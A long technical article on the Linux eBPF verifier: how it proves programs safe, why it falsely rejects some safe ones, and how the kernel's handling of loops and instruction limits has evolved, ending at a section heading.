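# What Conservative Code Verifiers Refuse: Loop Bounds, Complexity Limits and False Rejections in eBPF

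## What the eBPF verifier checks and why it must refuse some safe programs

eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) is a part of the Linux kernel that lets users load small programs into the kernel while it runs. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and a fault in its code can bring down the whole machine. An eBPF program attaches to a hook, a chosen point in the kernel, and runs each time execution reaches that point, for instance when a network packet arrives. Companies use such programs to route and filter traffic, to trace what their machines are doing and to enforce security rules. Before the kernel accepts a program, its verifier analyses the code. The verifier is a conservative checker: it rejects every program that it cannot prove safe, and so it also turns away some programs that would have run without harm.

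*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) attributes the demand for eBPF to how slow and risky the alternatives are. A company that changes the kernel has to stop its workloads, reboot every machine and test the result, which takes weeks or months across a large fleet. A bug missed in testing can crash production servers. A running kernel can load an eBPF program without a reboot. eBPF first appeared in Linux 3.18, in December 2014.

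### From C source to native code

Gbadamosi and colleagues follow one small program that drops every incoming IPv4 packet carrying UDP, a common transport protocol. The programmer writes it in C, and the compiler clang turns it into bytecode, which consists of instructions for an abstract machine with eleven 64-bit registers and a fixed-size stack. A loader, usually one that relies on the library libbpf, extracts the bytecode from the compiler's output file and passes it to the kernel through the `bpf()` system call. The verifier then examines the bytecode. If the verifier accepts it, a just-in-time compiler translates it into the processor's own instructions, mostly one for one, and the kernel returns a handle that the loader uses to attach the program to a network device. The program then runs on every packet the device's driver receives, before the rest of the kernel's networking code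 handles the packet.

The verifier can check programs written in any source language because it works on bytecode, but this means it checks only the compiler's output, not the original source code. It does all its work before the program first runs. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* page presents this as a trade of convenience for speed, since a program may be hard to get past the verifier but then runs at native speed without slow runtime checks.

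### The properties

The main requirements are these:

- Every memory access must fall inside a region that the program may use. A program may not read past the end of a packet or touch memory after freeing it.
- Registers must hold the right kind of value. A program cannot use an arbitrary number as an address, and it must pass arguments of the expected types to helper functions, the kernel routines open to eBPF programs.
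- Stack accesses must stay within the stack, and the program may read only those stack bytes that it has already written.
- Before it exits, the program must release the memory, locks and references to kernel objects that it acquired.
- The program must terminate.
- Kernel addresses must not leak into memory that ordinary user processes can read.
- A program may hold only one lock at a time, which rules out two programs each waiting for the other's.

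Individual hooks add their own rules. The verifier does not check that a program does what its author meant, nor does it check for races over the program's own data.

A program that fails any check does not run. The `bpf()` call returns an error, and the developer gets a log of what the verifier recorded after each instruction, ending in a one-line message. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) points out that this message names the instruction where the analysis stopped, but the program lost the needed information at an earlier instruction, which the developer has to find by hand.

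### How the verifier follows a packet program

The Linux kernel's *eBPF verifier* documentation contains a five-line program that prepares to read a packet. In words rather than bytecode, with the read itself as line 6, it runs:

```
1  r4 = address of the packet's end
2  r3 = address of the packet's start
3  r5 = r3
4  r5 = r5 + 14
5  if r5 > r4, leave
6  r0 = the two bytes at r3 + 12
```

The verifier simulates the program one instruction at a time, without an actual packet. At each point it keeps an abstract state, a record of what the registers and the stack may contain. The record for each register includes its type, which is unwritten, plain number, or one of several kinds of pointer. For a packet pointer, it also includes the pointer's offset from the start of the packet and the number of bytes from the start that the program has shown to exist.

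| Point in the program | r3 | r4 | r5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| after line 2 | packet pointer, offset 0, 0 bytes shown | packet end | unwritten |
| after line 4 | packet pointer, offset 0, 0 bytes shown | packet end | packet pointer, offset 14, 0 bytes shown |
| after line 5, no jump | packet pointer, offset 0, 14 bytes shown | packet end | packet pointer, offset 14, 14 bytes shown |

Execution continues past line 5 only if start plus 14 does not exceed the end, so the packet must have at least 14 bytes. The verifier records this for both r3 and r5, because they derive from the same pointer. Line 6 reads bytes 12 and 13, which are within those 14, so the verifier accepts the read. Without line 5 it would refuse the same read, even if every packet on that network were far longer than 14 bytes. Even with line 5, it would refuse a two-byte read at offset 13, which needs a fifteenth byte.

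For plain numbers, the verifier tracks a range and which bits are known. Suppose the program next loads a single byte of the packet. The verifier records a value from 0 to 255 whose upper 56 bits are zero and whose lower 8 are unknown. If the program multiplies the value by 14, the range becomes 0 to 3570, and the lowest bit is known to be zero because 14 is even. The program may add this number to a packet pointer, but it must compare the result with the packet's end before it can read there. The added number must also fit in 16 bits. Otherwise the sum could wrap around past the highest address, and the verifier would not accept a later bounds check as proof that the read is safe.

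Comparisons narrow numeric ranges in the same way. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a register in [5, 15] and a jump taken if it exceeds 10. The range becomes [11, 15] if the jump is taken and [5, 10] if it isn't. As of kernel 7.1-rc1, the verifier keeps four ranges for each number (signed and unsigned, over 64 bits and over the lower 32) as well as its known bits, and uses each record to tighten the others. For example, a four-bit value with range [2, 6] and bits 01x0, where x is unknown, can only be 4 or 6, so the range becomes [4, 6].

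When the verifier cannot tell in advance which way a branch will go, it copies the abstract state and analyses both continuations separately. Many other analysers merge the two states where the paths rejoin. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, in *Comparing the Precision of Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, point out that keeping the paths apart preserves facts that a merge could lose. However, the number of paths can double with each undecided branch. State pruning skips some of them, when the verifier has already found an equally or more general state safe at the same instruction.

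The Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/cnum_defs.h* (2026) shows developers in April 2026 replacing the verifier's separate signed and unsigned ranges with a single "circular number", an arc on a circle of all possible values. If a register holds either −1 or 0, the −1 read as unsigned is the largest possible value. An unsigned range that includes both must therefore include every value, while an arc can include only those two.

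### Soundness, precision and false rejection

A checker is sound if every program it accepts is safe. A false rejection occurs when a checker refuses a program that is safe on every input. Precision is how well a checker avoids false rejections, and it depends on how tightly the abstract states fit the values that can occur.

Soundness and precision can be defined exactly for single instructions. Write $\gamma(a)$ for the set of values that an abstract state $a$ allows, and let $f$ be an operation such as multiplication. A rule $F$ for updating abstract states is sound if, for every $a$, $f(x)$ lies in $\gamma(F(a))$ for every $x$ in $\gamma(a)$. A sound rule $F$ is at least as precise as another sound rule $G$ if $\gamma(F(a)) \subseteq \gamma(G(a))$ for every $a$.

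In an example from Shachnai and colleagues, a program masks a number to keep only its two lowest bits, then uses the result as an index into a four-byte array. The index can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. If the verifier's rule for masking gave the range [0, 8], which is sound but imprecise, the verifier would have to refuse this safe access. Good rules are not always obvious. If x lies in [142, 145] and y in [13, 15], the bitwise AND of the two can only be 0, 1, 12, 13, 14 or 15. Computing the AND only at the ends of the ranges gives at best [1, 14], which misses 0 and 15, so it is unsound. The tightest sound range, [0, 15], includes ten values that never occur.

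### What no checker can avoid

Suppose a checker for an ordinary programming language always answered, accepted no unsafe program and refused no safe one. For any program P and input x, we could write a program Q that simulates P on x and then stops. If safety requires termination, Q is safe exactly when P halts on x, so the checker could decide whether any program halts on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. The same problem arises without the termination requirement, because Q could instead read a forbidden address after the simulation, and it would then be safe exactly when P never halts on x. Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute; *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) contains a short proof based on the halting problem.

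A checker that always answers and never accepts an unsafe program must refuse some safe ones. It must refuse infinitely many, because a list of exceptions could fix any finite number. The programs that cause trouble can be ordinary. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) includes a C program that takes a polynomial and tries natural numbers in turn until the polynomial equals zero. Given $x_1^2 - x_2^2 - x_3^2 - 1$, it stops at (1, 0, 0), but given $x_1^2 + 1$, it runs forever. A checker that could predict whether this program stops for every polynomial could also decide which polynomials have natural-number solutions, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this.

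These theorems concern programs with unlimited memory, so they don't apply directly to eBPF. An eBPF program has a fixed stack and ten writable registers, so it has a finite number of possible states, and a checker with unlimited time could go through them all. But the ten registers alone allow $2^{640}$ combinations. Even a program without loops can be hard to check. For example, a program might read some input bits, evaluate a logical formula over them, and make an illegal access only if the formula is true. The program is safe exactly when no input satisfies the formula, and no known method decides this quickly for every formula. For a checker that has to finish while the user waits, this has much the same effect as undecidability.

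A programmer can sometimes provide a fact that a checker cannot work out. For certain loops, formal provers of the kind discussed in *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) rely on the programmer to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass.

### Refusals that better analysis would avoid

Most of the refusals that eBPF developers complain about have little to do with these limits. Some occur because the verifier stops after analysing one million instructions, counted over all paths. Gbadamosi and colleagues note that an endless loop, a loop that the verifier cannot prove will end, and a program that is too large all fail this way.

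Other false rejections come from coarse records. In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) describe a program that writes two stack traces one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. The first call to the helper function returns the number of bytes it wrote, `usize`, between 0 and 800. The second call starts at position `usize` and may write at most 800 − `usize` bytes, so it always stays within the buffer. The verifier records the starting position and the length separately, each as [0, 800]. It adds the two ranges to get [0, 1600] and rejects the program, because it keeps no record that the two numbers always sum to 800. Circular ranges would not help, since they too describe one register at a time. Cai and colleagues think analyses that relate registers are slow and add a lot of kernel code.

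The verifier can also reject safe programs when its records of a register's value contradict each other. In an example from Vishwanathan and colleagues, the known bits of a register fix its value at 15 while its range is still [0, 15]. The program jumps if the value is at most 10, so the jump is never taken. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it treated the jump as possible and narrowed the range to [0, 10]. Combining that with the known bits produced the impossible range [15, 10]. The verifier then reset the register to "anything" and continued analysing code that could never run, where an unsafe access could lead it to reject the program. Bugs of this kind persisted for more than three years. In one case, valid programs from Cilium, a networking system for clusters of machines, were refused after a reboot, and an entire cluster lost connectivity. Vishwanathan and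 colleagues add a fast test for such contradictions, which increases verification time by 1.48% on average.

The compiler can also cause the verifier to reject a correct program. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* includes a C function that adds one to a field of the packet's description and returns the lowest bit. When the function is compiled without optimisation, the bytecode tries to access memory through a register that the verifier has recorded as a plain number, so the program fails to load.

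The maintainers partly decide how much of this coarseness remains. Shachnai and colleagues found that the multiplication rule discarded all information when given negative inputs, and the kernel has since adopted their more precise rule. But in April 2026, the kernel developer Shung-Hsi Yu (2026), in a *bpf* patch discussion, found a proposed gain in precision less appealing once an associated bug was gone, unless the verifier was rejecting compiled programs that the patch would allow. Each refinement adds kernel code to maintain, and a mistake in it could make the verifier accept an unsafe program.

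### Who may load a program

Ordinary users could once load certain kinds of eBPF program, so the verifier had to protect the kernel from possible attackers. In practice, loading now requires privileges. In 2021, Daniel Borkmann's *bpf* patch added a kernel build option to disable unprivileged loading by default. When unprivileged loading is off, a process needs administrator rights or the narrower `CAP_BPF` permission. Ubuntu disabled it by default because people had kept finding security problems despite the restrictions and verification, according to its *Disable unprivileged BPF by default* notice.

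The checks therefore guard mainly against mistakes. An administrator with full rights who wanted to harm the kernel could load a kernel module, which no verifier examines, so falsely rejecting that administrator's own eBPF program gives no protection from an attacker. The checks also serve a security purpose, because a process that holds only `CAP_BPF` should not be able to take over the machine. Vishwanathan and colleagues still describe the verifier as the component that lets untrusted code into the kernel.

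## Loops over an array, from an outright ban to run-time cut-offs

Adding up the numbers in an array takes two lines of C:

```
for (i = 0; i < N; i++)
    sum += a[i];
```

Suppose a program loops over an array of N eight-byte elements in its own global data, where N is a constant. The program never reads outside the array and stops after N passes, so it is safe, but the verifier rejected it for almost five years. Kernel developers have since added several ways to write such a loop. They differ in how the verifier establishes that the loop ends and in how many instructions it has to analyse first.

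### The ban, and unrolling as the way round it

Before tracking any values, the verifier follows the program's possible jumps. It marks each instruction on first reaching it, and again after exploring everything that can follow. A jump to an instruction with only the first mark closes a cycle. Until Linux 5.3 (2019), the verifier rejected every program with such a jump, reporting a "back-edge". In *Bounded loops in BPF programs*, Corbet (2018) wrote that the technique worked but was heavy-handed, because it excluded a wide range of useful programs.

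The usual workaround was to have the compiler unroll the loop, writing out the body N times with no jump back. In the summing example, each element takes about two instructions, a load and an add, because its location is known at compile time. Before Linux 5.2, programs could have at most 4,096 instructions, so an array of much more than 2,000 elements did not fit. The number of passes also has to be fixed at compile time. If the length is known only at run time, the programmer has to choose a maximum and put an exit test in every copy.

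John Fastabend (2018), a developer at Cilium, described how programmers wrote unnatural code because the compiler could not easily unroll every loop. They kept changing it until the compiler produced something the verifier would accept.

The ban also usefully limited execution time, as the *bpfconf* summary (2019) of a kernel developers' meeting pointed out. Without loops, the verifier always walks at least as many instructions as the program's longest path contains, so its limit on analysis also limited how many instructions the program could execute.

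### Bounded loops: following every pass

Fastabend's proposal was to recognise loops by their structure and work out a bound from it. The kernel took a blunter approach. In *bpf: introduce bounded loops* (2019), Alexei Starovoitov, one of the maintainers of eBPF, let the verifier simulate every iteration, and credited the key idea to Edward Cree. This went into Linux 5.3. The loop no longer needs unrolling, and its bytecode amounts to this:

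```
1  i = 0
2  sum = 0
3  p = address of a
4  x = the eight bytes at p
5  sum = sum + x
6  p = p + 8
7  i = i + 1
8  if i < N, go to 4
```

The verifier reaches line 8 for the first time knowing that i is exactly 1, so it knows which way the jump goes. It returns to line 4, checks the next read, reaches line 8 with i equal to 2, and carries on until i equals N. There is only one path, but the verifier walks it in full. Lines 4 to 8 count once per pass towards the one-million-instruction limit. A loop that does more work on each element, say 120 instructions, uses up the limit much sooner:

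| Elements | 5 instructions per pass | 120 instructions per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 12,000 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 1,200,000, rejected |
| 250,000 | 1,250,000, rejected | 30,000,000, rejected |

All six programs are safe. The rejected loop over 10,000 elements would execute 1.2 million simple instructions, which would take a modern processor about a millisecond.

Branches inside the loop body increase the verifier's work, sometimes by a lot. Suppose the loop also counts negative elements, with `if (a[i] < 0) negatives++;`. The verifier has no information about the array's contents, so every pass splits into two paths with different counts. If the program only outputs the final count for a user to read, pruning removes nearly all of this extra work. The verifier marks a number as precise once a check has relied on its value, and it ignores differences in unmarked numbers when it compares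 states. Precision marks arrived in the same release as bounded loops, according to Paul Chaignon's *state pruning timeline* (2026). If the program then uses the count as an index into another array, the count becomes precise, and states with different counts no longer match. The verifier must then check about N²/2 combinations of i and the count. At seven instructions each, that is roughly 35,000 instructions for 100 elements, which passes, and 3.5 million for 1,000 elements, which doesn't.

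Loops whose length comes from the input cause a similar problem. eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* gives the example of scanning a packet up to the length stated in its header. That field has 16 bits, so the verifier follows the loop for up to 65,535 passes, even if no packet on the network exceeds 1,500 bytes. With 16 instructions in the body, the loop alone takes the verifier past a million instructions. The page's fix is to copy the length into a variable, cap the variable at 100, and loop up to that. The program may then scan less of the packet than its author wanted.

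Starovoitov's patch allowed backward jumps only in programs loaded with privileges, and it kept the ban on functions that call themselves.

### What a repeated state means in a bounded loop

While it follows a loop, the verifier compares its current abstract state with the states it saved earlier on the same path. If it finds an identical state saved at the same instruction, it stops and reports "infinite loop detected", because simulating more passes would keep returning it to that state and never reach the loop's exit.

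The verifier cannot use a saved state on the current path for ordinary pruning, because it has not yet followed that state to the exit. The patch therefore gives each saved state a counter of the branches from it that the verifier has yet to finish exploring, and the verifier prunes against the state only when the counter reaches zero.

An abstract state stands for many actual states, so a repeat does not prove that the program would run forever. Here is a loop over 128 elements that starts at a position taken from the input and runs to the end of the array:

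```
i = start & 127;
do {
    sum += a[i];
    i = (i + 1) & 127;
} while (i != 0);
```

The loop always stops within 128 passes. The verifier starts with `i` anywhere in [0, 127], and after the first pass the loop test narrows this to [1, 127]. On the next pass, adding one and masking gives [0, 127], and the test narrows it to [1, 127] again. By then `sum` is an unknown number on every pass, so the state repeats and the verifier rejects the program. If the programmer adds a second counter that goes from 0 to 127 and makes it the loop condition, the verifier accepts the same computation, because the counter has a new value on each pass.

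The check misses some infinite loops, such as one that adds one to a counter forever and so never repeats a state. Starovoitov acknowledges this in his comments and leaves such loops to the one-million-instruction limit.

After the verifier began accepting bounded loops, its limit on analysis still limited running time. The verifier never prunes against an unfinished state, so a run of the program cannot pass through the same analysed step twice. An accepted program therefore executes at most a million of its own instructions, excluding helper functions and tail calls.

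### `bpf_loop`: moving the loop into the kernel

In Linux 5.13 programs gained a helper function, `bpf_for_each_map_elem`, that calls a function of the program's choosing once for every element of a map, a table that the kernel keeps for eBPF programs. Linux 5.17 generalised this with `bpf_loop`, which takes a number of passes, up to 2²³ or 8,388,608, and the function to call on each one:

```
static long add(u32 i, struct total *t)
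{
    if (i >= N)
        return 1;
    t->sum += a[i];
    return 0;
}

bpf_loop(N, add, &t, 0);
```

With `bpf_loop`, the kernel counts the iterations, so the verifier does not have to prove that the loop ends. *A different approach to BPF loops* (Corbet, 2021) reports that one program took nearly 30 seconds to verify as a bounded loop and 0.15 seconds with `bpf_loop`. The program is less natural to write, because the loop body must be a separate function and any variables it shares with the surrounding code must be in a structure.

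The test at the top of `add` never succeeds at run time, because `bpf_loop` only passes values below N. The test is still necessary because the verifier treats `i` as an arbitrary number when it analyses the function, and would refuse the read without it.

At first the verifier analysed the loop function exactly once, which turned out to be unsound. Eduard Zingerman's *verify callbacks as if they are called unknown number of times* (2023) gives an example in which an index starts at 32 and the loop function sets it to 0. After the loop, the program uses the index to read from a two-element array. The verifier treated the index as 0, as it would be after one call, but if the function never ran, the index would still be 32 and the read would be far outside the array.

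Since Linux 6.7 the verifier has assumed that a function passed to a helper such as `bpf_loop` may run any number of times, including none, up to the loop count if that is known. Zingerman measured how this changed the number of states the verifier analysed. The number rose from 113 to 151 for one test program, `strobemeta`, and fell from 341 to 291 for another, `xdp_synproxy`. It changed by 2% to 15% for 23 of 186 programs from Tetragon, a security monitoring tool, and none of the 186 went from passing to failing. But the kernel developers first had to rewrite three of their own test programs. One of them called `bpf_loop` with an empty function inside an ordinary loop of 1,000 passes. The Linux kernel's *selftests/bpf* commit describes the work of verifying it as exponential under the new rule, whereas the verifier had treated it as a series of 1,000 calls under the old one.

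`bpf_loop` also lets a program run far longer than the verifier's analysis would suggest. The verifier might analyse fifty instructions of a program that executes hundreds of millions. The limit on stack depth, which Corbet expected to stop nested loops from running nearly forever, still allows two nested loops of 2²³ passes each. Their 2⁴⁶ passes would take about 19 hours at one nanosecond per pass, making the machine useless even though the program provably terminates.

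### Iterators: when a repeated state means the analysis is done

Linux 6.4 (2023) brought loops that look like C again. Andrii Nakryiko (2023), in *BPF open-coded iterators*, presented them as a further step towards less restrictive looping. With a macro from the library libbpf, the example becomes:

```
bpf_for(i, 0, N)
    sum += a[i];
```

Underneath, the program calls three kernel functions. One sets up an iterator, one returns the next number or nothing if the numbers have run out, and one cleans up. The verifier's work happens at the call for the next number:

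1. It splits the analysis there, as it would at an undecided branch. First it assumes that the numbers have run out, and follows the program from the loop to its exit.
2. Then it assumes that a number came back. It knows that i is between 0 and N − 1, so it accepts the read from `a[i]`.
3. It comes back to the call. The sum was exactly 0 before and is now unknown. No check has relied on the value of the sum, so the verifier widens it, which means that it replaces the recorded value by "any number".
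4. It analyses the body once more from this more general state and returns to the call with the same state as before. It stops there and accepts the loop.

The verifier passes through the body about twice, whether N is 100 or 100,000. For the 120-instruction body, it now analyses a few hundred instructions, down from 1.2 million when the body was in a bounded loop over 10,000 elements.

A repeated state therefore makes the verifier reject a bounded loop but accept an iterator loop. Let $S$ be the abstract state at the top of the loop, $F(S)$ the state after one analysed pass and, as before, $\gamma(S)$ the set of actual states that $S$ allows. If $\gamma(F(S)) \subseteq \gamma(S)$, a program that starts a pass inside $\gamma(S)$ also ends it there, and by induction this holds after any number of passes. $S$ is then a loop invariant, and since the verifier has checked the body starting from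 $S$, no pass can do anything unsafe. This argument holds for both kinds of loop, but it doesn't prove termination, because a program can stay inside $\gamma(S)$ forever. For a bounded loop, the verifier can establish termination only by simulation, and a repeated state shows that the simulation will never establish it. An iterator must eventually run out of numbers, and the kernel's code meets this requirement, so only safety is left to prove.

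This is sound only if the comparison of states is strict, and in the first version it was not. The commit *bpf: exact states comparison for iterator convergence checks* (2023) contains an unsafe program that passed verification as a result. A register starts at −16. Inside the loop, depending on a random number, the program either sets the register to −32 and starts the next pass, or uses it as an offset for reading the stack. The verifier first followed the path that sets −32 and returned to the top of the loop. It had not yet analysed the read, so it had no record that the register's value mattered. It therefore treated the states with −16 and −32 as equivalent and never checked the read at −32. Since Linux 6.7, the verifier has required an exact match for iterator loops, with widening to make such matches possible.

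Widening applies only to numbers that no check has relied on, and this produces a surprising failure. A programmer might keep a second counter next to the iterator:

```
int n = 0;
bpf_for(i, 0, 10) {
    n += 1;
    if (n == 1)
        first(i);
    else
        rest(i);
}
```

This loop makes ten passes, but the verifier rejects it for exceeding a million instructions. On the first pass the verifier tracks n as exactly 1, uses that value to decide the `if`, and so marks n as precise. On the next pass n is exactly 2, then 3, and no two states ever match. The iterator's bound of ten doesn't help, because the verifier does not count an iterator's passes. It continues after n has reached 10, and a higher instruction limit would only delay the rejection. The fix is to write `n = zero`, where `zero` is a global variable containing 0. The verifier cannot assume a global variable's value, so n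 starts as an unknown number and the state on the second pass matches the state on the first.

### `may_goto`: stopping the loop at run time

When Corbet wrote about `bpf_loop` in 2021, a reader asked in the comments why the kernel did not just count instructions while the program ran. Another reader, comex, replied that this would be easy to add, but that the verifier would still have to check types and memory accesses. Comex added that the verifier would become more complicated, because it would have to approximate the effect of running a loop an unknown number of times without simulating each iteration.

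By 2024 the work on iterators had given the verifier that ability, and the kernel got its counter. Starovoitov introduced it in *bpf: Introduce may_goto instruction* (2024). For most of a run `may_goto` does nothing. When the kernel decides that the loop has gone on long enough, it jumps out. Programmers use it through a macro, `cond_break`, in an ordinary C loop (with i unsigned and `zero` as above):

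```
for (i = zero; i < N; cond_break, i++)
    sum += a[i];
```

When it loads the program, the verifier reserves eight more bytes of stack for a counter, sets it to 8,388,608, and replaces `may_goto` with four instructions that read the counter, leave the loop if it is zero, subtract one and store it again. The counter guarantees that the loop ends, so the verifier can again treat a repeated state as a sign that its analysis is complete. Before the first pass, `i` may be any 32-bit number. The test `i < N` narrows it to [0, N − 1], so the read is within bounds, and adding one gives [1, N]. That range lies inside the one the verifier started with, so the verifier stops after a few passes through the body.

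Either of two small changes undoes this. If the loop starts with `i = 0`, the verifier tracks `i` as a precise constant, 0, then 1, then 2, and follows every pass just as in a bounded loop. Starovoitov warns about this case in his commit. If `i` is a signed integer, the test `i < N` still allows negative values, so the verifier refuses the read because it might fall before the start of the array. At run time, all three versions start `i` at 0 and add up the same numbers.

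With the new instruction, the verifier accepts loops that never end on their own. In a test that Starovoitov (2024) posted with the patches, a `for (;;)` loop increases a count on every pass and can exit only through `cond_break`. The verifier accepts the program, which returns 8,388,608. In a more useful example, according to the cover letter for the series, the kernel's code for matching wildcards such as `*.txt`, `lib/glob.c`, works when recompiled as an eBPF program.

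In 2025 Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi replaced the fixed count with a clock, in *bpf: Add verifier support for timed may_goto*. His reason was that programs which implement their own locks may need to wait longer than 8 million passes allow. The program now counts down from 65,535, and when it reaches zero it calls a kernel function that reads the time. If 250 milliseconds have passed, the loop ends. Otherwise the count starts again. Where the just-in-time compiler for a processor does not support this, the old counter remains. Dwivedi timed empty loops on an Intel server:

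| Loop | Passes before it stopped | Total time | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `may_goto` with a counter | 8,388,608 | 3 ms | 0.36 ns |
| `may_goto` with a clock | 589,674,932 | 250 ms | 0.42 ns |
| `bpf_for` | 8,388,608 | 10 ms | 1.19 ns |

A loop can run past the quarter-second limit because the code reads the clock only once every 65,535 passes and starts timing at the first reading. If each pass takes 10 microseconds, the loop runs for about 1.3 seconds before `may_goto` can stop it. `may_goto` ends only the loop, so the program continues with whatever the loop had computed so far, which would be a partial sum in the summing example. Any later `cond_break` in the same function fires at once. Dwivedi treats limiting the whole program's running time as a separate problem, to be solved once the kernel can cancel programs.

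The check was still in place in October 2026. *Adding KASAN support to eBPF* (Lothoré, 2026) shows the compiled function comparing the elapsed time with 249,999,999 nanoseconds and calling `bpf_prog_report_may_goto_violation` once that limit is passed. The kernel used to refuse loops that it could not prove finite, but now it lets them run and reports the ones it has to stop.

### Plain loops in 2026

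The original two lines of C, with `i = 0` and no macro, still go through the bounded-loop analysis. In December 2025, the abstract of Zingerman's talk *Loops handling by BPF verifier and what should we do about it?* listed overly crude widening among the verifier's remaining problems with loops. His proposal at a 2026 summit, *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, returns to the kind of structural analysis that Fastabend prototyped eight years earlier.

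SCEV stands for scalar evolution, a technique compilers use to express a variable as a formula in the number of passes through a loop. For a counter that starts at $i_0$ and grows by a fixed amount, the formula is $i_k = i_0 + k \cdot \text{slope}$. From this and the exit test, the verifier can compute the largest possible $k$ before it enters the loop. If the test is `i < 1000` and `i` starts at 0, the verifier widens `i` to [0, 999] for the body, gets [1, 1000] after the increment, and finds that this fits inside the range it has already covered. It visits the loop twice instead of 1,000 times. The verifier proves termination from the formula instead of by simulation, so here too it can accept a repeated state.

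Variables that have no such formula are harder to handle. Suppose a value p changes irregularly on each pass. Once i is widened to a range, the verifier cannot determine on which pass the loop exits, so it explores an exit on every pass, each with a different p. A loop of 1,000 passes then leaves 1,000 states to follow after it, which is worse than not widening at all. Zingerman's current version avoids this by keeping the verifier in the loop until the computed number of passes has run out, but the verifier then has to follow every pass again. He is considering two alternatives. The verifier could widen only when every changing register has a formula, which would exclude many loops. Or it could widen irregular registers to "any value", which would make every loop quick to verify but may cause false rejections.

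He tested the prototype on about 6,700 programs, 382 of which needed more than 10,000 analysed instructions. Among those, the count fell by more than half for 89 programs and by 10% to 50% for another 54. The best cases went from 230,000–340,000 instructions to 10,000–41,000. But 38 programs that had passed now failed, five of them by hitting the one-million-instruction limit. Another 33 still passed but needed more analysed instructions, and four of these, versions of one scheduler's start-up routine, needed six to twelve times as many. Because it breaks working programs, the change cannot go into the kernel as it stands, and the slides present it as work in progress.

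### What a language loses when every program must halt

Two results from 1967 describe the general drawbacks of guaranteeing termination. *The Complexity of Loop Programs*, by Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie, studies a language called LOOP. Its variables hold natural numbers, and it has four kinds of instruction: set a variable to zero, copy one variable to another, add one, and repeat a block X times. The number of repetitions is the value of X when the loop begins, and nothing inside the block can change that number, so every LOOP program halts. `bpf_loop` is the same construct, with the count capped at 2²³.

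Meyer and Ritchie proved that LOOP programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, which include addition, multiplication, powers, primality testing and almost anything else people compute in practice. They also showed that programs without nested loops run in time proportional to the size of their largest input. Loops nested two deep allow running times up to a fixed stack of exponentials, and loops nested three deep allow towers of exponentials whose height grows with the input. Some computable functions grow too fast for any depth of nesting, so no LOOP program computes them.

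If every program in a language halts, and a procedure can list all the programs as $P_1, P_2, P_3, \dots$, then some computable function cannot be written in the language. Define $d(n) = P_n(n) + 1$. Running $P_n$ on $n$ and adding one computes $d(n)$, and this always halts. But $d$ differs from each $P_n$ at the input $n$, so no program in the language computes it.

Manuel Blum's *On the Size of Machines* concerns functions that the restricted language can compute. For any computable increasing function $f$, however fast it grows, there are a number $n$ and a primitive recursive function such that a general-purpose language computes the function with a program of at most $n$ characters, while every LOOP program for it has more than $f(n)$ characters. This version has a short proof. Let Q be a general-purpose program that contains the number $n$. Given an input $x$, Q computes $f(n)$, lists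 all LOOP programs of at most $f(n)$ characters, runs the $x$-th program on $x$ and returns the result plus one, or returns 0 if the list is shorter than $x$. Q always halts, and it disagrees with every program on the list, so no LOOP program of at most $f(n)$ characters computes the same function. A longer one does, because Q's result is non-zero for only finitely many inputs and a table can hold those. Q consists of a fixed text plus the digits of $n$, so for large $n$ it has fewer than $n$ characters.

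Like Rice's theorem, these two results do not transfer directly to eBPF, and one reason is again the limited memory. Any function of limited data can in principle be written as a finite table, which a program can look up without loops. Even the outright ban on loops therefore made no function mathematically impossible to compute. It made programs longer, and the cap of 4,096 instructions meant that some were too long to be accepted. Summing 10,000 elements takes five instructions per pass with a loop and about 20,000 instructions without one.

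The other reason is that Blum's Q would take too long for any kernel hook, with or without a verifier. It runs every program on its list, and some of those take longer than the age of the universe. If general programs and LOOP programs are both limited to T steps, most of the gap in program length disappears. Any general program that finishes within T steps can be turned into a LOOP program by storing its current position in a variable and putting it inside a loop that repeats T times and carries out one step on each pass. The LOOP program is only moderately longer than the original. `may_goto` similarly adds a counter to a loop that the verifier could not otherwise show to be finite.

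The limit also applies to each run separately, so a program can continue its work over successive runs. According to Nicolai Ort's notes in *eBPF's Abilities and Limitations* (2024), a conference demonstration ran Conway's Game of Life in eBPF. Each run loaded the grid, computed the next generation and set a timer to start the next run, so the game could go on indefinitely although each run was short.

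The restrictions on loops thus rule out few functions that a kernel programmer could use, but they determine which programs for a function the verifier accepts, and how long and odd those programs must be. A run-time counter solves only the termination problem. The verifier must still find one state that covers every pass and keeps every read inside the array, which is why the loop with a signed index fails even though the kernel would have stopped it in time.

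## BMC and Cilium under the one-million-instruction limit

A program without a single loop can also exhaust the verifier's limit, because every undecided branch can double the number of paths. Take a packet program that makes a series of unrelated tests and adds a different power of two for each one that succeeds:

```
index = 0;
if (port == 80)    index += 1;
if (ttl < 5)       index += 2;
if (length > 512)  index += 4;
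...
```

Each line takes about three instructions: load the field, test it, add. With $k$ independent tests there are up to $2^k$ paths. The verifier does not start each path from the top. It returns to the last branch with an unexplored side and continues from there, so it analyses the first line once, the second twice, the third four times and so on. With an exit instruction at the end of every path, the total is

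$$3(1+2+4+\dots+2^{k-1})+2^k = 4\cdot 2^k-3.$$

| Tests | Instructions in the program | Paths | Instructions analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 29 |
| 10 | 31 | 1,024 | 4,093 |
| 17 | 52 | 131,072 | 524,285 |
| 18 | 55 | 262,144 | 1,048,573, rejected |

No run of the 18-test program executes more than 55 instructions. A higher limit would help very little, because each extra test doubles the verifier's work. A limit of ten million would admit 21 tests, up from 17.

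### How state pruning brings the count down

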